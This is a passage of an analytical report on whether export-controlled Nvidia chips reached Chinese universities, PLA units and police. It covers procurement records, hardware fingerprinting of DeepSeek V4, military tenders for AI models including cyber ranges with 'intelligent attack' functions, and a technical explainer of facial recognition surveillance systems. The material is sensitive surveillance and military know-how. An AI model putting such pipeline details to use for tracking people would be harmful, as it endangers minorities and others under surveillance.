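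C4ADS also says the universities used their academic status to justify imports while obscuring their links to military and intelligence bodies. The examples in its fact sheet are too weak to establish this. Shanghai Maritime University's link to the defence industry is that it has supplied a ship design institute ultimately owned by a state shipbuilder. The university sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, and had not yet awarded the tender. A facial recognition server at Minzu University raises a concern about policing rather than weapons.

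Tsinghua also kept buying advanced AI infrastructure. WireScreen (2026) identified 54 purchases over seven months, with awards between November 2025 and May 2026 for A100s, H100s and the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. David Barboza, WireScreen's chief executive, said in the announcement that advanced hardware "continues to reach" Tsinghua, but WireScreen did not conclude whether the hardware was delivered or how the suppliers got it.

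WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026), the summary of that study, emphasises the suppliers, many of which also do business with defence-affiliated universities and institutes. These links help investigators trace how chips circulate, but they are poor evidence of how Tsinghua uses them, because the same supplier can sell to both weapons designers and civilian researchers. Some of Tsinghua's computing has a clearly civilian purpose. For example, Tsinghua University's *清华大学神经影像计算存储系统购置项目* (2026), a tender with a budget of 30 million yuan, is for a system to process microscope images of nerve tissue.

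H200s first appear in these records in mid-2025, before the US allowed any sales to China. Reuters found in *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* that dozens of universities and institutes had bought or sought them. The PLA's Air Force Medical University, for example, issued a tender in August 2025 for eight H200s to support medical AI and biosurveillance, the monitoring of disease outbreaks and other biological threats. Much of the stated work could also take place in a civilian hospital.

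Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* covered only institutions that support the armed forces or the defence industry. At least seven such universities were seeking H200s, and more than 25 universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, in records dating back to 2011. Many of those records predate the export controls, so the larger figure does not measure diversion. Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations and no sign that the universities wanted large numbers of chips.

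The most recent collection is Baptista's review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, which Reuters published in November. It covers two of the Seven Sons as well as universities with no obvious defence role, such as Shenzhen University. The table lists the purchases for which the most detail is available.

| Date | Buyer | Chips | Price (yuan) | Seller | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
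| June 2024 | Tsinghua University | H100s | Not reported | Beijing Jinghong Anxin | Not reported | Burgiss |
| July 2024 | Tsinghua University | H800s | Not reported | Nanjing Gezhiwu | Not reported | Burgiss |
| July 2025 | Harbin Institute of Technology | Eight A100s | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Baptista |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four A100s | Not reported | Unigroup Guoxin | Communications management platform | C4ADS |
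| March 2026 | Beihang University | Four A100s | Not reported | Not reported | Machine learning | Baptista |
| April 2026 | Beihang University | Four A800s | 489,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Baptista |
| September 2026 | Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 | Not reported | Not reported | Baptista |
| October 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University, management school | Two H200s | 874,700 | Shaanxi Bosuan | Not reported | Baptista |

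The prices look realistic, since the newer and more powerful chips cost more. They work out at about 122,000 yuan for each A800, 257,000 for each H100 and 437,000 for each H200. The stated purposes are much less informative, because only two of the eight entries give one, and almost everyone who uses an A100 uses it for "machine learning".

These counts also miss tenders that describe a chip without naming it, because a search for "Nvidia" or "H200" would not find them. Live in the Future (2026) describes a study by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. They found tenders from late 2025 in which universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. The H200 has exactly that amount, and no Chinese chip in production had that much.

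### Nvidia's partners and the companies' replies

Some of the sellers are Nvidia partners. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply universities, companies or laboratories on the Entity List. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons and subsidiaries of three large defence contractors. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan.

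The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products or that the goods were delivered. One of the partners is Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou), whose parent company calls itself an elite Nvidia partner. Since 2023 Amax has won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan from four of the Seven Sons. Almost half of that came from one bid to supply Nanjing University of Science and Technology with servers whose chips matched Nvidia's specifications. Another company's chip could have met that requirement, and The Wire China found no record of whether Amax fulfilled the contracts.

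Nvidia told The Wire China that companies are free to join its partner network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us". This is a fair point, since the partner directory is partly a marketing list. Nvidia didn't answer questions about how it checks the partners that do receive its products.

Nvidia has responded to the other reports by saying that the products were old stock and the quantities small. In April 2024 it said the tenders Reuters had found were for products that were widely available before the restrictions and were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte said they had complied with the law and would investigate further. In March 2026 Super Micro declined to comment on the documents, a week after US prosecutors charged its co-founder and two other people over an alleged smuggling scheme. The company says it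 was a victim of that scheme.

The argument that the chips came from old stock was stronger in 2024 than it is now. It is still plausible for the A100, which Nvidia could sell freely to most Chinese customers until October 2022, though unsold cards from that time must be getting scarce. But a university that obtained H200s in the summer of 2025 could not have bought stock left over from lawful sales, because the US has controlled the H200 since 2023 and did not allow it into China until the policy changed at the end of 2025.

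Nvidia is right that the quantities are small, at least in the published records. Most of the purchases are of two to eight chips, which is too few to matter to a company like Alibaba but could matter to a laboratory. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that a single server with eight GPUs is enough to adapt one of China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. A small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales therefore does not show that the chips are used harmlessly.

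### Two H200s for a management school

On 21 October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, posted a record of buying two H200s for its management school. According to Baptista, the price was 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) and the seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for which Reuters could not find contact details. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to questions.

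The sale probably broke US rules, whatever the management school does with the two chips. They may have entered China under the eased H200 policy, on a licence for someone else. But that policy left the Entity List restrictions in place, and since 2019 the US has had a policy of denying most licence applications for this university.

The use is much less clear. Baptista reports no stated purpose, so the idea that it is civilian is an inference from what a management school normally does. The school's other purchases support that inference. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Procurement Project of the Intelligent Financial* (2025) records 638,000 yuan for an "experiment cabin" for studying financial analysis and decision-making. A school that had just built such a laboratory might well want two H200s to run language models on company accounts.

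Management research also includes logistics, scheduling and the control of large engineering projects, which matter to an air force or a missile manufacturer. Another department could borrow the machine, too. The university's cybersecurity school, for example, says it carries out important national cyber tasks and has a national defence innovation team, according to Bloomberg.

In January 2026, however, that school awarded two contracts of its own, each for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Together they cost 882,700 yuan, almost the same as the price of the management school's two chips. Since the school can rent sixteen H200s for that price, it has little reason to hide a purchase of two behind the management school, although it might want a machine on campus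 for a project with sensitive data.

Other contracts at the same university are closer to its defence research. In April 2026 one of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s, to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers use these to calculate the stress on a wing or the flow of air around it, for both airliners and fighters. The Wire China also found a request from the university for servers to process data collected by drones. Both purposes are more specific than the management school's, but neither is enough to identify a military project.

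Several ordinary university records would help settle the matter if outsiders could see them. A signed acceptance form, for example, would establish delivery. Zhengzhou University's *郑州大学政府采购货物合同* (2023), a civilian university's contract for goods, requires the buyer and seller to inspect the goods together and sign a form within seven days of their arrival.

The application an academic files before a purchase would show more about who wanted the chips. Zhejiang Normal University has put one online, requesting 7.2 million yuan for 30 workstations with eight RTX 5090s each. It lists the applicant, the building where the machines will stand and the account that will pay for them, and has boxes to tick for teaching and research. A similar form from Northwestern Polytechnical could show whether the money came from the management school's teaching budget or from a defence project. It might still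 be vague about the task, since the Zhejiang form lists only deep learning, large AI models and scientific computing.

Grant records could fill part of that gap, because a grant usually has a title and a funder. If a grant to study retail supply chains paid for the two H200s, a civilian use would be very likely. A grant from a weapons manufacturer would suggest a military use. The affiliations of the people with accounts on the machine are also relevant, since a researcher may hold posts in both the management school and a defence laboratory.

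Published papers are the most accessible of these records because authors often name the hardware they used. A Reuters review carried by The Mainstream (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Tsinghua, Sun Yat-sen University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used four H200s to train a model that detects whether an image was made by AI. The paper identifies a use for the chips, which no award notice can do. At least one of the universities, Tsinghua, has documented defence ties, but newspapers, censors and intelligence analysts could all use such a detector. The paper's list of institutions doesn't show which of them held the chips or whether the chips were rented.

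Bloomberg found that several listed institutions also state on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips, which is good evidence that they run the chips but not that they use them for any particular project. For the management school, the most useful evidence would be a paper that names the two H200s, describes the task and lists its funders and authors.

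## Military use of AI models trained on restricted chips

A military unit can benefit from restricted chips without owning or renting one. If a company trains a model on them and publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download the weights and run the model, even on a computer with no internet connection. Training may take thousands of Nvidia chips and two months, but the unit needs only enough hardware to run the finished model, and that hardware can be Chinese.

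Bresnick treats military use of models trained on restricted chips as a separate route from buying the chips. The main example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models rivalled leading American ones in January 2025. DeepSeek trains on US hardware and appears repeatedly in PLA procurement documents. It is difficult to link a particular military system to diverted hardware this way, because an investigator must know which version of a model the military unit ran, which chips trained that version and how the company got them. A tender usually gives only the model's name.

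### Tenders for DeepSeek, Qwen and other models

McFaul and Bresnick reviewed PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese developers. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. A civilian ministry could use a model for all of these tasks except the flight path analysis. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, and another was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

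In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province published a notice for a cyber range, or practice network. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions.

All four are requests, the weakest of the five stages of evidence. McFaul and Bresnick took them from a larger study of the PLA's language-model purchases, which they described as forthcoming in April 2026. CSET does not appear to have published the study by early December, so there is no count of how many of the requests in it led to contracts.

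The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cited more recent notices in a joint November report on the spread of Chinese models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), those notices also name Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. One buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help with writing medical records and making clinical decisions. A notice dated 10 July, for a military cyber range, uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui notice. IANS does not give the year or the unit for the July notice, so both notices could belong to the same project. The committees named no real military operation that involved DeepSeek.

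The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors.

A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters said in an October 2025 investigation, published in BusinessWorld, that it could not verify this. Neither account identifies the chips that trained the model.

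### Which chips trained the models

The DeepSeek models available in 2025 were probably trained on H800s, chips with slower interconnects that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of them to train V3, which it released in December 2024 and then used as the basis for its R1 reasoning model. The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on that many chips, according to Nvidia records quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). If DeepSeek bought the H800s before the ban, the Anhui cyber range and the flight-path system may involve no diverted hardware.

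A PLA laboratory sought sixteen H100s in May 2025 to run "DeepSeek-70B", which is probably DeepSeek's adaptation of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. If so, Meta rather than DeepSeek did most of the training, on chips it bought lawfully.

The evidence is different for DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Unemployment Labs, traced V4 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has not licensed for China.

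The method relies on the random numbers that a developer assigns to a model's weights before training. A GPU generates these numbers in parallel, and their layout depends partly on how many processor cores it has. A B200 or B300 has 148 cores, while a GB200 or GB300 has 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of them in the published weights. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of layouts and seeds (the numbers that start random sequences) for ones that reproduced those traces.

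Sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, but the strongest matches for six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It is slightly weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on them, since a developer could set the starting values on one machine and train on another. The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, which might have been by renting them abroad. US officials also worried that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*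 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The table compares the dated notices with the chips used to train the models available at the time. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H200, which all have the same fingerprint.

| Notice | Requested system | Models named | Likely training chips | Source of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adaptable model for a military office network | GLM | Not established | IANS |
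| March 2025 | Cyber range | DeepSeek and others | H800s for DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek | H800s | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | H800s for DeepSeek, Hopper for Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on an isolated network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Blackwell for DeepSeek V4, Hopper for the others | IANS |

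Only the May notice was published late enough to refer to a model that shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and that buyer could have chosen any of the other three model families. However, a unit that bought servers in January could have installed V4 on them a few months later without publishing anything.

### US allegations against DeepSeek

US officials accuse DeepSeek of evading the chip controls and knowingly helping the Chinese military. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond making its models public. The official said that procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement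 data (Reuters, in Taipei Times, 2025).

The alleged services matter more than the 150 mentions, because a supplier can put DeepSeek into a military system without DeepSeek knowing. But the official spoke anonymously and is not reported to have named an institution or a contract. A State Department spokesperson repeated the general accusation on the record in October 2025.

The same official said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. Two months earlier, according to another Taipei Times (2025) report, the House Select Committee had suspected DeepSeek of using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that are now restricted. Some of those chips could be H800s bought while they were legal. The fingerprint method can't show whether they were, because it can't distinguish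 an H800 from an H100.

The allegations about Blackwells are more specific. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for server companies to inspect the installations, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to the Deccan Herald's version of the story, the official would not say how the government got this information.

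Unemployment Labs has since supported the claim about the type of chip, but the official is still the only source for the location. The location matters more legally, because a Blackwell cluster in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly be diverted hardware, whereas one in Malaysia might have been lawful to rent.

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions for any of these stories, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond in June 2025. After the Blackwell allegation, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues" but did not address how DeepSeek got its chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that allegation. It had told Reuters in January 2026 that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).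 Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the concern about models, because the PLA can use domestic chips to run a model that a company trained on Nvidia's.

Nvidia made that statement in response to a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee. Moolenaar had obtained records showing that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s in 2024. He acknowledged that there was no public indication at the time that DeepSeek was a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer. His evidence of later military use came from the Jamestown Foundation and another think tank, so the letter doesn't independently confirm their findings.

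The US government may have better evidence than it has published. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reports that the planned grounds were support for military and intelligence operations.

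Zhipu, already on the Entity List, may have closer contact with the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a Cyberspace Force bureau responsible for signals intelligence and cyber espionage had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

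### Use by police

Chinese police are also trying out DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese policing journals that describe using it to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video, combine case data and write incident reports. Most of these applications were still pilots in October 2025, and Jamestown concluded that police used DeepSeek mostly to draft documents. However, its source for that conclusion is a 2024 book published before the release of the models that made DeepSeek famous.

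Moolenaar's letter relies on the Jamestown study but makes police use sound more advanced than the study does, describing DeepSeek as part of systems for predictive policing and "internal repression". The study does not identify the model version or the hardware used in any of the police applications, so there is no established link to diverted chips. It also does not document a censorship office using DeepSeek. The State Department official's separate claim that DeepSeek shares user information with China's surveillance apparatus is about the company handing over data, not about police running its models.

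### Whether this is an end use of diverted hardware

In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for detecting targets in remote-sensing images, and stated that it had trained the detection model on A100s. This is a direct military use of the chips, although they may have reached China before the export controls took effect. The use is less direct when a PLA unit downloads a general-purpose model that DeepSeek trained, because the chips were used for commercial training and the military task runs on other hardware.

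US rules cover chips used to develop military items. If DeepSeek used diverted chips to adapt a model for a PLA institute, that would be a military end use in the ordinary sense, which is why the alleged technology services matter. A military user downloading a published model is a different case. The H200 rule bars military users from receiving the chips or accessing them remotely, but Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for guidance that would also prevent "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek", which suggests that the rule does not clearly cover published models.

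There is still a case for counting the benefit to the PLA, whatever the law calls it. One diverted cluster can produce a model that hundreds of units copy for free, and an inspector who visited those units would find no restricted chips.

Chinese military researchers also build on US models, which does not require diverted chips. Researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence work, Tom's Hardware reported. If using a model made the PLA an end user of the hardware that trained it, the PLA would also be an end user of Meta's data centres. Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and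 patents.

Diverted chips therefore contribute the difference between the best model the PLA can get and the best it could have got without them. McFaul and Bresnick similarly argue that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, build China's most capable models, so slowing those laboratories would eventually slow the PLA. Their claim is about the pace of Chinese AI as a whole, so it can't be tested by tracing one chip to one weapon.

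The difference may be small for translation or medical records, which older models can handle, but it could be much larger for cyber operations. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The committee also believes that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models, which would make Llama a poorer substitute than it once was. But the newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could read had Hopper fingerprints, so this advance can't be attributed to smuggled Blackwells.

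Better models also don't remove the PLA's other constraints. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, The Decoder's summary of an article by the CSET researchers, notes that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons platforms and the electromagnetic signatures of radars. A commercial laboratory with more Nvidia chips would also lack that data.

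## Surveillance and facial recognition contracts

Chinese police have only begun to test language models, but they have used facial recognition for years. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, cites an estimate that China has 700 million facial recognition cameras. The true number is probably lower. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that China has about one camera of any kind for every two people, which is also roughly 700 million. The estimate therefore seems to include cameras without facial recognition.

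Surveillance contracts often describe the intended use more precisely than military tenders do, because the buyer has to tell the supplier which doors, cameras and alerts it wants. But they rarely name a restricted chip, partly because of how these systems work.

### How a facial recognition system works

Surveillance systems usually have to compare one face with everyone in a database. This is harder than confirming that a person matches the photograph on an identity card, which may be all a door lock has to do.

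A camera first records and compresses video. A small AI model looks for faces in each frame, and the software crops the clearest image of each face and rotates it until the eyes are level. These steps take little computing power, so many newer cameras and door terminals do them on a small built-in chip. Older cameras send their video to a server, where one graphics card can handle many streams.

A second model converts the cropped face into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. The developer trains this model on a large collection of labelled photographs so that pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A door terminal can do the conversion itself, but an operator with hundreds of ordinary cameras is more likely to use a server with cards designed for running trained models, such as Nvidia's T4 from 2018.

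The software then searches the database for the most similar vector. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the best score is above the operator's threshold, the software reports a match. Each comparison takes so little computing that an ordinary processor can search tens of thousands of faces almost instantly.

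False matches become more common as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A scan against 50,000 faces then has about a 5% chance of producing a false match, but a scan against five million faces produces five on average. The operator can raise the threshold for a match, but the system will then miss more of the people it is supposed to find. A former police officer in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live, told the AP that cameras there often misidentified people.

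When a matched person is on a watch list, the system sends an alert to a guard or police officer, usually with the photograph, time and place. Haver (2022), in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, found a "facial comparison early warning system" in late-2021 bidding documents from the police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang. The system stores images and records centrally so that police can later trace where someone has been or combine the sightings with hotel and phone data. This part mostly needs hard drives, database software and ordinary processors.

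Some systems also sort faces by apparent age, sex or ethnicity. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal in London, describes Chinese national standards and tenders that include detection of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This sorting adds another small model to the system but doesn't change the kind of hardware it needs.

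Data-centre chips are most useful for training facial recognition models, which police rarely do themselves. A company such as SenseTime or Hikvision can train a model once and sell thousands of copies, so the chips used for training may be nowhere near the cameras.

### A school contract in Xinjiang

Kondi reviewed about 420,000 projects approved by local authorities in Xinjiang and by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms, companies and schools there. The study searched these for projects that mention data centres and examined two in detail, one at a school and the other concerning the regional arm of China Telecom. Kondi presents the two cases as illustrations and warns readers not to extrapolate from them.

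Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which the Corps operates, signed a contract in October 2024 for a "smart campus" system, due by March 2025. The contract was worth 796,900 yuan (about $113,000), less than Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school paid for two H200s in 2026.

The contract includes 15 Hikvision facial recognition terminals, five to control access to the cafeteria and ten at building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces, identify a person in under 0.2 seconds and detect attempts to fool it with a photograph. The system logs students' attendance, meals and movements around the campus, including when they enter and leave the dormitory. If a student breaks a curfew or enters a restricted area, the system sends an alert with the student's photograph and personal details.

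Kondi lists ordinary computers: ten ASUS desktops with Intel Core i5 processors and Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti graphics cards, and a video editing workstation with an Nvidia RTX 3050 and 64 terabytes of storage. The documents give the RTX 4060 and AMD's RX 7600 as alternatives for running the software that produces the dormitory attendance reports. People mostly buy these cards to play video games. The cards are below the performance limits for AI chips, and Kondi states that the US has never subjected them to export controls.

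The graphics cards' role is not entirely clear. Kondi writes that the desktops handle the facial recognition, but terminals that each hold 50,000 faces and respond in 0.2 seconds can presumably match faces without the desktops. The desktops may register new students, analyse other video or just display the results. The editing workstation may have nothing to do with monitoring students.

The purpose of the system as a whole is clearer, because the school specified curfew alerts and dormitory tracking in the purchase. Kondi notes that critics regard vocational schools in the region as sites of indoctrination and forced assimilation, but doesn't describe Yanqi itself as a place of detention. The contract is unusually explicit about the intended use, but it doesn't establish that the supplier installed the system or that the school runs it as planned.

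Kondi also uses the case to argue that stopping buyers from reselling or rerouting chips is very difficult. That may be true, but Yanqi is a poor example, since a supplier could buy these cards in a shop. C4ADS (2026) recommends mandatory checks after shipment for technology going to regions with documented atrocities. Such checks might work for servers, but individual gaming cards would be hard to track.

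The US has sanctioned the buyer, the Corps, and some US restrictions apply to a buyer whatever the product, so a seller might have needed permission even for a gaming card. Kondi doesn't examine whether permission was needed, which would depend on who sold the cards and where they were made.

Intel processors also appear throughout the other data centre projects in the study. Some of these projects require compatibility with Nvidia or AMD products, and others rely on equipment from companies such as Dell and Cisco. All the technology Kondi identified in these documents was below the threshold for banned chips. A compatibility requirement is also weaker evidence than a purchase, because the buyer may only want new Chinese equipment to work with older American machines. Kondi separately mentions plans to install restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang data centres, but doesn't connect these plans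 to any surveillance contract.

### A server at Minzu University

The facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, a Beijing university for ethnic minorities, is the closest thing in the procurement records to a restricted chip bought for facial recognition. Its stated purpose is a "smart classroom". C4ADS lists the server among examples of "restricted U.S.-designed AI hardware" and marks the contract as awarded.

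C4ADS doesn't give the chip model, number of chips, price or seller. The underlying contract may name a restricted chip, which would explain why C4ADS included the contract, but readers can't check this because C4ADS provides its data only on request. A server for a few classrooms wouldn't normally need an A100, although a supplier might include one in a larger order.

It is uncertain how the university uses the server. Smart classrooms commonly use facial recognition to take attendance, and some systems also try to measure whether students are paying attention. Either use would be surveillance of students, many of them from minorities, but neither would necessarily involve the police. C4ADS calls the purchase "particularly concerning" because of the Communist Party's record of using facial recognition against minorities. That record is a good reason to investigate the server, but it isn't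 evidence of what the university does with it.

### Requests from military bases

The PLA requests for facial recognition that Probasco and colleagues studied are mostly for guarding bases. Units asked for cameras that could recognise people wearing masks, software to identify people by how they walk, and "liveness" checks to distinguish a living person's face from a photograph. One unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras, including wearable pinhole cameras, along with over 250 drones.

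Some of the specifications are demanding. One request specified storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. Far fewer people than that work at any base, but the figure could refer to five million images of a much smaller number of people. Other requests set an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. If this refers to false matches, a search among five million different faces would still produce at least one false match about 40% of the time.

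The most significant request for domestic surveillance was for visitor terminals that could exchange information in real time with the Ministry of Public Security's mobile police network, which would presumably let guards check visitors against police records. Other units wanted tools to scan thousands of people's posts on WeChat, Douyin and Weibo, or to find "illegal" images on phones. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether these tools were meant for soldiers, civilians or others.

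None of the described surveillance requests lists an AI chip by name. Most of the equipment would be cameras, terminals and storage, which Chinese companies make in large quantities, except perhaps for hard drives.

### American technology in Chinese policing

The Associated Press (AP) investigation is the fullest account of how US technology reached the Chinese police. Its reporters used leaked emails, confidential government documents and interviews with more than 100 people. They also had over 4,000 procurement bids from the magazine ChinaFile, according to the AP's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state" over 25 years.

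Most of this business was done openly. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, the main national policing system. IBM's agents also sold i2, a program for analysing links between people, to police in Xinjiang and elsewhere. One former agent, Landasoft, copied i2 to build software for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged 24,412 people in Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in 2017. The authorities detained most of them. IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police.

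The platform shows how much repression is possible without advanced AI chips, since its tasks mainly required databases and ordinary processors. According to Kang, the software combined police, travel and other records and attached labels such as "studied abroad", and administrators then questioned people and calculated risk scores.

The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until the US imposed sanctions. In 2022, Nvidia wrote on its WeChat account that two smaller firms, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by how they walk. Nvidia told the AP that those relationships had ended and that it doesn't work with the Chinese police.

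These sales are evidence that surveillance companies found Nvidia's chips useful, but they aren't cases of diversion. Nvidia dealt with the companies openly, and the AP's list of detailed findings doesn't include a smuggled AI chip. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the US restricted exports of police equipment such as restraints and helmets, but those rules hardly applied to the computing hardware used for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*.

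Four lawyers told the AP that sales like these could have gone against at least the spirit of US export law. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist at the University of Kansas, called the issues a "gray area" and stressed that he would need more facts to call violations more than "possible."

Haver, writing for the security company Recorded Future, reached a similar view three years earlier. Chinese police bought American products through trade fairs, distributors and local subsidiaries, and many of these products very likely fell outside the export controls. Police in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital hard drives in the first half of 2022. Some police buyers wrote that the American product was better than its Chinese equivalents, while others needed to match equipment their partners already had.

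It is less clear whether Chinese police systems use diverted chips today. Kang cites procurement records to report that Nvidia and Intel chips "remain critical for Chinese policing systems", but doesn't name the models or explain how they were obtained. Maintenance contracts from 2025 cover police systems that include older American equipment, so some of the chips may have been installed years ago. Others may be unrestricted cards like those at Yanqi.

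### Surveillance firms on the Entity List

The US has tried to stop these sales mainly by restricting exports to named buyers. In 2019 it put SenseTime and seven other Chinese AI companies on the Entity List over human-rights abuses in Xinjiang, according to The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020). Hikvision was added the same year. Haver counts 21 Chinese police bodies that BIS added to the list in 2019 and 2020.

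For surveillance, a listing can matter more than the limits on chip performance, because it applies even to a weak graphics card that anyone else in China may buy. But it covers only the listed organisation, so legally separate subsidiaries have generally remained free to buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that a small change to the rules had let SenseTime sidestep its restrictions.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that would automatically restrict any company at least 50% owned by listed entities (BIS, 2025). It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

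An unlisted subsidiary, like any other buyer in China, still needs a licence to import an A100. Being unlisted therefore matters most when it buys weaker hardware, which is what facial recognition mostly uses.

### No confirmed case of diverted AI chips

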